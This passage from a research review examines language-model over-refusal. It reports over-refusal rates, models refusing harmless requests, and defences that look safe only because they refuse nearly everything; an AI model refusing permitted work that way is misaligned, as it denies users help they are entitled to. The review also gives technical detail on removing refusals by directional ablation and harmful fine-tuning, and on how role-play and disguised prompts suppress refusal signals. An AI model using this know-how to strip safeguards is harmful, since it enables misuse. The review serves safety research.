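| Llama 2 7B | 73.5 → 34.0 → 23.0% | 24.0 → 7.7 → 3.0% | 0.2 → 2.1 → 1.4% | 46.8 → 47.0 → 46.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.0 → 41.0 → 27.0% | 28.0 → 6.0 → 3.0% | 0.2 → 0.2 → 0.2% | 53.7 → 53.6 → 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 → 14.0 → 13.9% | 4.0 → 3.3 → 1.0% | 0.4 → 0.4 → 0.5% | 76.8 → 76.8 → 76.0% |

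In Gemma, GOAL reduced both over-refusal and harmful replies. In the Llama 2 models, ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture that included harmful requests had already achieved most of the reduction in over-refusal, and GOAL improved on it. In Qwen3, the newest of the four models, there was little left to improve. Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to seven of the 516 harmful requests after GOAL, compared with one before, so it kept nearly all of its warranted refusals but not every one.

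Harmful examples matter for choosing which directions to subtract, as well as for the training data. When Chen and colleagues subtracted ten random directions instead, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was 40.4%, worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. With directions taken from ordinary examples, it was 48.8%. Subtracting the directions taken from harmful examples, without the contrastive loss, gave 28.1%.

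A reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless, so three people also judged answers from Llama 2 7B to 200 harmless requests. They rated 66.5% of the answers helpful and correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.0% after GOAL.

### Contrastive refinement before safety training

GOAL repairs a finished chat model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* intervenes earlier, on a base model that has not yet learned to refuse. It targets *K*, the similarity through which a refusal learned on one request *x* spreads to another request *x′*. With *y* as the reply in training, the full formula is

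Δlog *π*(*y* | *x′*) ≈ −*η* · *A*(*x′*) · *K*(*x′*, *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *G* measures how far the model's token scores for the training request are from what the desired reply requires. *K* converts that gap into changes in the token scores for the other request. *A* converts those changes into changes in log probability, and *η* is the learning rate.

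If *x* is a request for help killing a person and *y* is a refusal, *G* is large early in safety training because the model doesn't yet refuse. If *K* is also high, training on this refusal makes the model more likely to refuse the question about the Python process too. The paper applies the formula only to the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

The remedy is to lower *K* before any refusals are taught:

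1. Take 250 harmless requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, without replies.
2. Train the first half or so of the model's layers with a contrastive loss like GOAL's, which pushes the two groups' activations apart at a middle layer. Leave the later layers fixed.
3. Carry out ordinary safety training on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 other harmful requests paired with refusals.

Steps 1 and 2 take less than a minute to run. Afterwards, *K* between the two groups was substantially lower. During the safety training that followed, the probability of refusing rose only for harmful requests.

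The paper also tries to prove that pushing activations apart must lower *K*, but the proof has a gap. It shows that two quantities are each at most a third, and then concludes that the first is at most the second. The measured fall in *K* is therefore better evidence than the theorem.

The table compares ordinary safety training, the same training with XSTest's harmless requests and suitable answers added, and contrastive refinement followed by ordinary safety training.

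| Model | Training | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, OKTest | Harmful compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 66% | 13% | 5% | 71% |
| | Harmless examples added | 47% | 15% | 5% | 72% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 29% | 6% | 6% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 41% | 11% | 7% | 61% |
| | Harmless examples added | 41% | 13% | 9% | 60% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 15% | 8% | 9% | 59% |

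The same 250 harmless requests helped far more in the contrastive stage than as extra training examples. General ability declined somewhat. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model chose its answers over those of the ordinarily trained version only 46% of the time. In a smaller Qwen model, a longer contrastive stage made the decline worse.

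Chen and colleagues tried contrastive refinement on Llama 2 7B with data similar to their own. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was 27.0%, compared with 23.0% for GOAL, and harmful compliance was 3.5%, compared with 1.4% for GOAL. The comparison is slightly biased towards GOAL because contrastive refinement is meant to be applied before safety training, which Llama 2 7B had already undergone.

### Leaving out the stock sentence

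A developer can also change the refusals in the training data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason, such as that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. Only the replies to the requests differed between versions of the training data.

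A model trained on only the reason for a refusal learns to decline without saying that it declines. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way gave instructions for blowing up a balloon, but when asked how to blow up a house, it warned that doing so was illegal and could kill people. The version trained on full refusals refused both requests. The table shows the rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OKTest | Harmful compliance, MaliciousInstruct |
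|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 61% | 59% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 52% | 56% | 2% |
| 15 different refusal sentences, each with a reason | 45% | 45% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 56% | 54% | 4% |
| Reason only | 29% | 40% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 20% | 28% | 5% |

Dropping the stock sentence halved over-refusal on XSTest and raised harmful compliance on one test set by four points. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, compliance stayed at 2%. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability was 54.1% with the full refusals and 53.3% with reasons only. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 51% to 25%, while harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 6% and average accuracy rose from 47.1% to 47.7%.

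These experiments kept the share of refusals fixed, so they provide a test that was missing from Liu and colleagues' work on repetitive refusals. Varying the stock sentence cut over-refusal by about 15 points, so repetition does cause some of it. The polite opening increased over-refusal almost as much as the stock sentence did, even though it contains no refusal, presumably because it appeared before every reply to a harmful request and nowhere else. A model can then learn to associate a few alarming words with the opening, and the opening with declining.

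Another experiment supports this explanation. Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to replies to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. Its answers to questions about killing, drugs and stealing hardly changed.

The method is meant for developers who write the safety data. Every version in the study started from a base model, so the results offer little guidance on repairing a model that has already learned to open with "I'm sorry".

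### Harmless requests framed like attacks

Many attacks hide a harmful request inside a role play or a hypothetical story. When developers train a model on such attacks, it may start to refuse every role play. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent this by adding harmless requests with the same framing to the training data.

They gave the chat version of Llama 3 8B 5,000 disguised harmful requests, sampled 64 replies to each, and had three classifiers vote on whether each reply was harmful. They kept the 2,388 requests that drew both harmful and safe replies, and used one of the model's safe replies to each as the desired answer. For harmless requests with the same framing, they used one of the model's helpful replies. The mixed versions alternated between harmful and harmless requests. One pair of runs used the half of the harmful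 requests that had drawn harmful replies most often, and the other pair used a random half.

| Llama 3 8B | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests framed like attacks refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest attacks, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks only | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
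| Random attacks, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Mixing undid much of the damage, but over-refusal still ended higher than it started, and the model also handled plain harmless requests badly. A smaller Llama model, with three billion weights, did worse, refusing 52% to 66% of the harmless requests framed like attacks, compared with 14% before. The method therefore reduces the side effects of new safety training but does not yet repair over-refusal. The trigger-matched examples that Xue and colleagues used have the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues report no scores for general ability.

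Their control run has some bearing on the condition on *H*. They trained the same model for as long on ordinary harmless requests, using its own replies as targets. Harmful compliance on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. This training did not reward answers over refusals, so leaving out harmful requests was enough to loosen some refusals.

### Offering a safe alternative

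All these methods assume that a model must either answer or decline. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a move away from that choice, which includes OpenAI's safe-completion training (2025). This training centres on whether the reply is safe, and encourages the model to give a short explanation and an alternative that the policy allows. A shopping assistant asked where to buy cocaine could decline to name a source and offer information about treatment. If a customer asked for coke and the assistant mistook the drink for the drug, the reply might still include a list of soft drinks.

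Safe completion makes mistaken refusals less harmful but not necessarily rarer. Under XSTest's original scoring, a reply that offers only an alternative would still count as a refusal.

Kwon and colleagues' own method, AltSteer, seeks similar replies without training. It changes activations while the model runs:

1. Compare the activation at the end of the prompt with a refusal direction at every layer, and average the cosine similarities. If the average is zero or below, leave the model alone.
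2. Otherwise, add two vectors to the activations as the model writes. One is the refusal direction. The other is the difference between prompts that ask for an explained refusal and prompts that ask for a bare one, minus the part that lies along the refusal direction.
3. Shift the balance during the reply. At token *i* of a maximum of *T*, multiply the refusal vector's starting strength by 1 − √(*i*/*T*) and the alternative vector's by 1 + √(*i*/*T*).

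When the reply reaches a quarter of its maximum length, the refusal vector has fallen to half its starting strength and the alternative vector has risen to one and a half times its starting strength. The reply therefore begins as a refusal and shifts towards something useful.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that received an alternative | 24.5% → 74.6% | 89.8% → 90.3% |
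| Share of those alternatives that were unsafe | 8.6% → 18.0% | 6.1% → 8.0% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 6.4% → 6.4% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.6% → 74.3% | 82.9% → 83.2% |

With AltSteer, Llama gave many more safe alternatives but also more unsafe ones. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe alternative, which rose from about 2% to about 13%. An increase that large would fail most versions of the condition on *H*, even though Llama still refused nearly as often. AltSteer changed little in Qwen, which already offered alternatives. AltSteer makes refusals more informative, but it did not reduce over-refusal in either model, so it doesn't replace the methods that do.

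### Tests with attacks and with altered weights

A model's rate of compliance with direct harmful requests is a poor guide to how it responds when someone tries to get round a refusal. Gupta and colleagues tested disguised requests throughout. Kim and Kim added four test sets that include such requests. On average, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 20% of the requests in these sets after training on reasons only and 21% after training on full refusals, so leaving out the stock sentence did not make the model easier to trick. The papers on GOAL and contrastive refinement describe some of their test requests as jailbreak prompts, but neither describes applying an attack method to the repaired model. Kwon and colleagues likewise used standard sets of harmful requests.

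None of the five papers includes, among its main results, a test of the repaired model after further fine-tuning, removal of a refusal direction or another change to its weights. The outcome for AltSteer is easy to predict because the method does not change the weights, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave it off. A simple test for the methods that train the model would be to apply the same attack, with the same effort, to the model before and after the repair and compare harmful compliance.

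## Whether lower over-refusal makes the remaining refusals easier to remove

There is an argument that a repaired model would do worse than the original under the same attack. It has three steps:

1. A model that refuses precisely relies on a narrow signal, which is present for harmful requests and absent for nearly all others.
2. A narrow signal is easy to erase, because an attacker has only one thing to find and remove.
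3. Spreading the signal more widely would make it harder to erase, but more harmless requests would then set it off.

If all three steps hold, developers have to choose between making refusals precise and making them hard to remove. A company about to publish a model's weights would have a reason to leave some over-refusal in place.

The argument uses "narrow" in two senses. In step 1 it describes which requests the model refuses, and in step 2 it describes how few directions or weights inside the model produce the refusal. A model could refuse only a small set of requests and still use many directions or weights to do so. The argument therefore requires evidence that the two kinds of narrowness occur together in language models.

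### A precise defence that fine-tuning quickly undid

The best evidence for a conflict comes from *HARC*, which researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities published in July 2026. They measured the harmfulness and refusal signals, which Zhao and colleagues had found to be separate directions, on prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Role-play prompts suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Reworded requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. With the first two kinds, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing its harmful reply, too late to stop it.

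HARC trains the model so that the two signals rise together. Let *p*₁ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the user's request and the harmfulness direction. Let *p*₂ be the same measure for the refusal direction, taken at the end of the full prompt. The losses are

harmful request: *L* = max(0, 0.5 − *p*₁) + max(0, 0.5 − *p*₂)

harmless request: *L* = max(0, *p*₁) + max(0, *p*₂)

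Suppose a disguised harmful request has *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.1. The first term of the loss is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For a harmless request with *p*₁ = −0.1 and *p*₂ = 0.2, the loss is 0.2, and training weakens the refusal signal.

HARC applies similar losses to the activations at the start of the reply, to catch requests that the model represents as harmful only once it begins to answer. Two further loss terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and penalise any change in its replies to harmless ones. The coupling losses act only on the harmfulness and refusal directions, in at most four layers.

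The researchers then simulated an attacker with access to the model's weights by fine-tuning each defended version of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples. The table compares HARC with ordinary safety training on the same data, circuit breakers, and RepBend, a method whose loss covers all the model's layers. The harm score is the average of a judge's ratings across four kinds of trick prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

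| Training | Harm score, trick prompts | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot | Harmful examples needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 7.4% | |
| Ordinary safety training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 27.5% | similar to HARC |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 8.1% | about 160 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 5.4% | about 400 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 80.5% | not undone |

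HARC made the model much harder to trick, while over-refusal fell on one test set and hardly changed on the other. But about 160 harmful examples were enough to return the model to its undefended behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the narrowness of HARC, because an attacker has to disturb only the small region it changed. Circuit breakers, which alter the whole activation at two layers, lasted longer. RepBend, the broadest of the three methods, withstood the attack but refused nearly all the harmless test requests.

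The results for HARC, circuit breakers and RepBend match the conflict argument's prediction, but those for ordinary safety training do not. Ordinary safety training isn't confined to two directions and over-refused far more than HARC, yet its protection failed about as fast. Circuit breakers are also evidence against step 3, because their protection lasted longest among the usable methods, even though their over-refusal rate was roughly that of the untrained model. In this small comparison, a method's over-refusal rate was a poor predictor of how long its protection lasted.

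HARC's precision comes mainly from its penalty for changing harmless replies, rather than from its narrow target. Adding the penalty to ordinary safety training reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 23.9% to 6.5%. Adding the coupling losses reduced it by only another three points, to 3.5%. Those losses helped more against trick prompts, where they roughly halved the harm score. The penalty isn't tied to any direction, so a developer could presumably combine it with a broader defence.

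Narrowness may still be part of the explanation. The researchers did not test this by widening HARC while keeping everything else fixed, and circuit breakers differ from HARC in training data as well as breadth. They ran the fine-tuning attack on only one model. In versions of Llama with 70 billion weights and Qwen with 72 billion, HARC again cut the harm score sharply, but this time it raised over-refusal, in Qwen's case from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot.

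### Hiding the refusal direction

To use directional ablation, an attacker must first estimate the refusal direction from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe a defence from J.P. Morgan that is meant to disrupt this estimate.

INSEP makes harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart along the refusal direction. With *p* as a request's value along that direction, the separability is

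*d* = (average *p* for harmful − average *p* for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

In the earlier two-number example, harmless requests average 1.4 along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 6.4. If each group has a variance of 1, *d* = 25/2 = 12.5. If training shrinks the gap between the averages to 0.5 and the variances grow to 2, *d* falls to about 0.06, and the attacker gets almost nothing useful by subtracting one average from the other.

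A model could also reach a low *d* by losing the ability to distinguish the requests at all, and would then refuse everything or nothing. INSEP therefore minimises four terms together:

*L* = *λ*₁ · *d*/*d*₀ + *λ*₂ · *R* + *λ*₃ · *C* + *λ*₄ · *P*

Here *d*₀ is the separability before training. *R* is the loss on the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and *C* is the loss on its answers to harmless ones. *P* is the loss on refusals when someone has already written an agreeable opening for the model's reply. The researchers leave out cases where the original model made a mistake, so training does not reinforce its over-refusals. At every step, the method also trains on the requests that are still easiest to separate.

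Brugere and colleagues checked the result on a Llama model with one billion weights. Before training, a random harmful request had a higher value along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, the figure was 48.8%, which is about chance. However, a different direction, which takes account of how activations vary, still separated the two groups almost perfectly. Removing that direction instead did not help the attacker: the harm score was 0.036, compared with 0.032 after removing the usual refusal direction. In the undefended model, the scores were 0.395 after removing the different direction and 0.540 after removing the usual one.

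So the model could still tell the requests apart and still refused the harmful ones, even though neither of these two directions controlled its refusals. According to the conflict argument, this combination is unlikely. On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, INSEP cut the harm score after direct ablation from 0.801 to 0.052, while over-refusal rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

A further experiment on Qwen gives a rough estimate of how much over-refusal the protection adds. Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP without the separability term and compared it with the full version. The term cut harm after ablation from 0.381 to 0.052 and raised over-refusal from 4.8% to 6.7%. Step 3 predicts this trade-off, but it is small, and with three training runs of each version, part of the two-point rise could be chance. Dropping the term for harmless answers raised over-refusal much more, to 29%, and only 59% of replies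 were coherent.

### Replacing the signal with an alias

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, also tries to spoil the attacker's estimate, but by editing the weights directly instead of training. Some of a model's weight matrices write into the residual stream. If *W* is one of these, the method replaces it with

*W′* = *W* + (*A* − *R*)ᵀ*RW*

The rows of *R* are directions linked to refusal, and the rows of *A* are small random vectors called aliases. In the two-number example, the output (5, 5) has a value of 7 along the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). The edit subtracts 7 times that direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), and adds 7 times an alias. If the alias is (0.02, −0.01), the new output is (0.94, −0.67). Truong then corrects the later matrices that read from the residual stream, so they respond to the altered activations much as they did to the original ones.

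Truong measured a refusal score rather than a refusal rate. The score is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. In Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it, so the attack still largely worked. The defence also cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 34%. Truong did not measure over-refusal, but Brugere and colleagues did when they tested the method on other models.

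### Defences that only looked safe

Their comparison covers seven defences, five attacks and eight chat models with one to 14 billion weights. Four of the attacks edit the weights to remove refusal directions, and the fifth writes the agreeable opening. Besides INSEP, refusal aliases, ART, Booster and circuit breakers, the defences include ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing when someone removes its refusal direction, and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains it to behave safely when its activations are disturbed. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were:

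| Defence | Harm, direct ablation | Harm, most effective attack | Over-refusal | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 5.1% | 99% |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 6.4% | 100% |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 5.8% | 98% |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.770 | 5.1% | 99% |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.862 | 8.1% | 87% |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 3.9% | 99% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.797 | 0.909 | 5.0% | 99% |
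| Refusal aliases | 0.041 | 0.117 | 33.0% | 54% |

Refusal aliases rank first on harm score alone, but nearly half of that model's replies were incoherent, and it refused a third of the harmless requests. Low harm scores came with similar problems on other models. LAT lowered a small Llama model's harm score to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Circuit breakers gave Mistral 7B a score of 0.011, but only 62% of its replies were coherent. Refusal aliases gave a small Gemma model a score of 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question. At least one defence had a lower harm score than INSEP on six of the eight base models, and Brugere and colleagues attribute every case to a damaged model.

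Cases like these may explain some of the appeal of the conflict argument. A model that refuses everything passes any attack test that counts only harmful replies, so over-refusal looks like protection. To avoid rewarding this, Brugere and colleagues combine their measures into one score:

score = (1 − average harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of general knowledge retained)

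Directness is the share of replies that try to answer the question, and the last factor cannot exceed 1. For INSEP on Qwen, average harm over the five attacks is 0.075, the lowest of the three directness shares is 0.936, and no knowledge is lost, so the score is (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 = 0.87. INSEP averaged 0.80 over all eight models. Circuit breakers came second with 0.56, and the undefended models averaged 0.47. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model at least once.

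Brugere and colleagues, who developed INSEP, also designed the score and the comparison. INSEP is the only method with a training term aimed at the fifth attack, but it still ranked first on average, and on seven of the eight models, when they left that attack out. A more serious limit is that the attackers mostly drew their requests from the same public collections as INSEP's training data, although INSEP gave similar protection in one test with a separate collection. When an attacker could also choose among five positions in the prompt, INSEP's worst harm score on the smallest Llama model rose to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered it to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction tailored to the defended model, and they do not claim that INSEP is secure against every such attempt.

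Among the defences that left Qwen coherent at least 97% of the time, over-refusal ranged only from 3.9% to 6.4%, while harm after direct ablation ranged from 0.052 to 0.797. A model's over-refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to whether ablation will work on it. ReFAT did have the lowest over-refusal and gave almost no protection, while INSEP had the highest and gave the most. But their over-refusal rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points, an increase a developer would probably accept for so much protection.

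### Changing how the refusals are written

INSEP and refusal aliases start from a finished chat model and try to keep its behaviour the same. Another approach changes what the model says when it refuses. Labunets linked the concentration of refusal in a few directions to refusals that open with the same words, so more varied refusals might be harder to remove.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried this with long refusals. They had GPT-4o write replies to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, followed by a refusal and an explanation of why helping would be wrong. They fine-tuned three chat models on these replies and 5,711 harmless requests with answers, then ablated each model's refusal direction. The table shows refusal rates for harmful requests before and after ablation.

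| Model | Original chat model | Trained on long refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction for each trained model, choosing the direction whose removal did the most damage while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. Removing it also weakened other abilities in some models. Llama's general knowledge score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and 11% of its replies stopped making sense. They take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's other functions.

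The study did not measure over-refusal, so it does not test step 3. Both Qwen models refused more harmful requests after the training, so they may have become more cautious in general. The study also did not include a version trained on the same requests with short refusals, so some of the protection may come from the extra safety training rather than from the length or variety of the replies.

Still, Kim and Kim's experiments give some reason to hope that better-written refusals could both reduce over-refusal and be harder to remove. Leaving out the stock sentence and keeping only the reason halved over-refusal on XSTest. Those refusals differed from the long ones, which still contain an explicit "no", and Kim and Kim did not test ablation. But if stock phrases cause some over-refusal and also make refusals easy to remove, replacing them would improve both precision and durability, contrary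 to the conflict argument.

### Which refusals survive later training

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (November 2026) examined whether the wording of refusals also affects how well they survive fine-tuning. They suspected that a refusal with fixed wording is easy to learn and easy to lose because it has so little to do with the request. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of replies.

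The size of the gradient in the last part of the model measures how strongly a reply changes that part during training. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, close to the 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, but 26.2 for a fixed explanation and only 7.3 for a reply written for the particular request. Teaching the fixed refusal therefore resembled teaching an arbitrary sentence, while the request-specific replies were already close to what the model might have written.

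In the main experiment, three base models were trained on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests. The harmful requests were paired with either fixed refusals or request-specific replies that explained the harm. Each model was then trained further on 10,000 ordinary examples. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that received a harmful reply before and after this second round of training.

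| Model | Fixed refusals | Request-specific replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

After the later training, every model was safer with request-specific replies than with fixed refusals. In Qwen, this was only because the request-specific version started out safer. Its harmful replies rose by 30 points, compared with 26 for the fixed-refusal version. The later training weakened safety clearly less in the request-specific version of Llama, and slightly less in that of Mistral. Zhang and colleagues checked over-refusal only in Llama, where the two versions had comparable rates on XSTest, so the safer version had not simply become more cautious.

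These gains are small compared with the losses. Even the best of the models gave harmful replies to 59% of the test requests after ordinary training that was not designed to do harm. Preference training made one Mistral model much safer at first, so that it answered almost no harmful requests, but the same second round of training raised its rate of harmful replies to 75% with standard preference pairs and 71% with more natural ones. An attacker who picks the training data could presumably do more damage with fewer examples.

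### Ablation and fine-tuning need separate answers

These results suggest that lowering over-refusal does not have to make the remaining refusals easier to remove by directional ablation. INSEP protects refusals from several weight edits while only slightly increasing over-refusal, and the results for long refusals also support this, though not conclusively. A developer can make refusals precise without leaving them dependent on a single direction that an attacker can easily estimate. Precision and resistance to removal were compatible in models of up to 14 billion weights, against attackers who had not adapted to the defence, but this does not guarantee that they are compatible in a frontier model.

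Combining INSEP with GOAL or contrastive refinement could make each method undo the other's effect. GOAL and contrastive refinement reduce over-refusal partly by separating the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, whereas INSEP pulls them together along the refusal direction. INSEP left the two groups separable along other directions, so the methods need not conflict, but a developer would have to check.

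Fine-tuning is different because few defences withstand it. In a side test on the smallest Llama model, Brugere and colleagues tested all seven defences against 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The table compares the resulting harm scores with those from the most effective ablation attack on the same model.

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Most effective ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
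| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 (refused everything) |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.716 | 0.527 |

After fine-tuning, every defended model ended within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four ended slightly worse. Brugere and colleagues therefore left fine-tuning out of their main comparison. TamperBench had already found similar results for strong attacks on larger models. TAR was a partial exception, but it made the models much less capable.

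Refusals are already easy to remove, so reducing over-refusal can't make them much less durable. For an open-weight model, it hardly matters whether the safeguards fail after 160 harmful examples or 400, because attackers can train for as long as they like. The difference matters more to a provider that sells fine-tuning and limits how much harmful data gets through. If reducing over-refusal halved the number of harmful examples needed to remove a model's refusals, a few that slipped past the provider's screen would do more damage. HARC's comparison doesn't show whether this happens, because the methods it compares differ in much more than how often they over-refuse.

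### The missing experiment

These five papers compare different defences, most of which are meant to leave over-refusal unchanged. None of the papers reduces a model's over-refusal while keeping its warranted refusals, and then applies the same tampering to the original and repaired versions.

Truong comes closest to testing this, almost by accident, by including Wang and colleagues' false-refusal edit among the defences it compares. But before any further tampering, the edited Llama 3 8B answered 42% of harmful requests, up from 2%, and its refusal score had dropped from 10.0 to 1.3. In Wang and colleagues' own test on Llama 3 8B, harmful compliance rose by only three points. Because Truong's version had already lost most of its warranted refusals, ablating it again could not show whether reducing over-refusal makes the remaining refusals easier to remove.

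A proper test could start by comparing Llama 2 7B before and after GOAL, which greatly reduced its over-refusal and kept nearly all its warranted refusals. For ablation, the attacker should estimate a separate refusal direction for each version and have the same number of attempts on both. For fine-tuning, both versions should be trained on the same harmful examples in the same order, with harmful compliance measured after every few dozen examples. A single strong attack would be useless because it would probably push harmful compliance near the maximum in both versions, hiding any difference in how easily their refusals can be removed.

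The test also needs a third version of the model, trained for as long as the repaired one but on data that does not reduce over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary harmless training weakened some refusals by itself, so the repaired model might lose its refusals sooner just because it had more training. There would be good evidence that lower over-refusal was the cause only if the repaired model also lost its refusals sooner than the third version.

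## Who may lower a model's refusals

A developer who wants to keep a model's warranted refusals must first decide which ones are warranted, and that sometimes depends on who is asking. A bank may hire a penetration tester to break into its network and report the weak points. The tester might ask a model for the same attack code as a thief who plans to rob the bank. Such work is dual-use, meaning that the technique is the same and only the user and the permission differ. OpenAI's rules for security customers forbid dual-use work done with malicious intent or without authorisation.

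The model should therefore refuse the thief, but refusing the tester's identical request is an over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench can't capture this difference because they give each request a single label. A model that treats all users alike will either refuse the tester or help the thief, unless somebody lowers its refusals for the tester alone. The developer, a customer who fine-tunes the hosted model, or anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this.

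### Developers who serve verified users

In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at exploiting software flaws for wide release. OpenAI, by contrast, offered a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to anyone who passed its highest level of verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Both companies now run programmes with several tiers, and OpenAI's is called Daybreak. The table shows who can apply, according to OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

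| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised attacks, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
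| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attacks on power grids, flight systems or bank transfers, with permission |

A filter that runs alongside the model can block a security tester, and so can the model's own trained refusals. When OpenAI introduced the two Daybreak tiers in August, Blue removed the filters and Red added models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on an internal set of requests about advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with filters and 2.0% without. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol with further training, completed 95.0%.

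Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol itself declined nearly everything. But in Jordan's tests of Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, most refusals came from the classifier. A developer who wants to help testers therefore has to find out whether the model or the classifier is stopping them.

OpenAI's test measures only completion, so a model with no safeguards would score 100%. The announcement gives no harmful compliance rate for other subjects, such as biological weapons, and leaves further evaluations to a later system card. The announcement also doesn't show whether the extra training weakened refusals that OpenAI meant to keep.

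Anthropic has relied more on filters. Its Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, classifiers pass flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. Unlike refusals that share a mechanism inside the model, a filter can be switched off for one customer and one subject. For example, customers verified for security work are still subject to Anthropic's biology safeguards. However, the model itself may refuse verified customers' requests, even for work that their tier allows.

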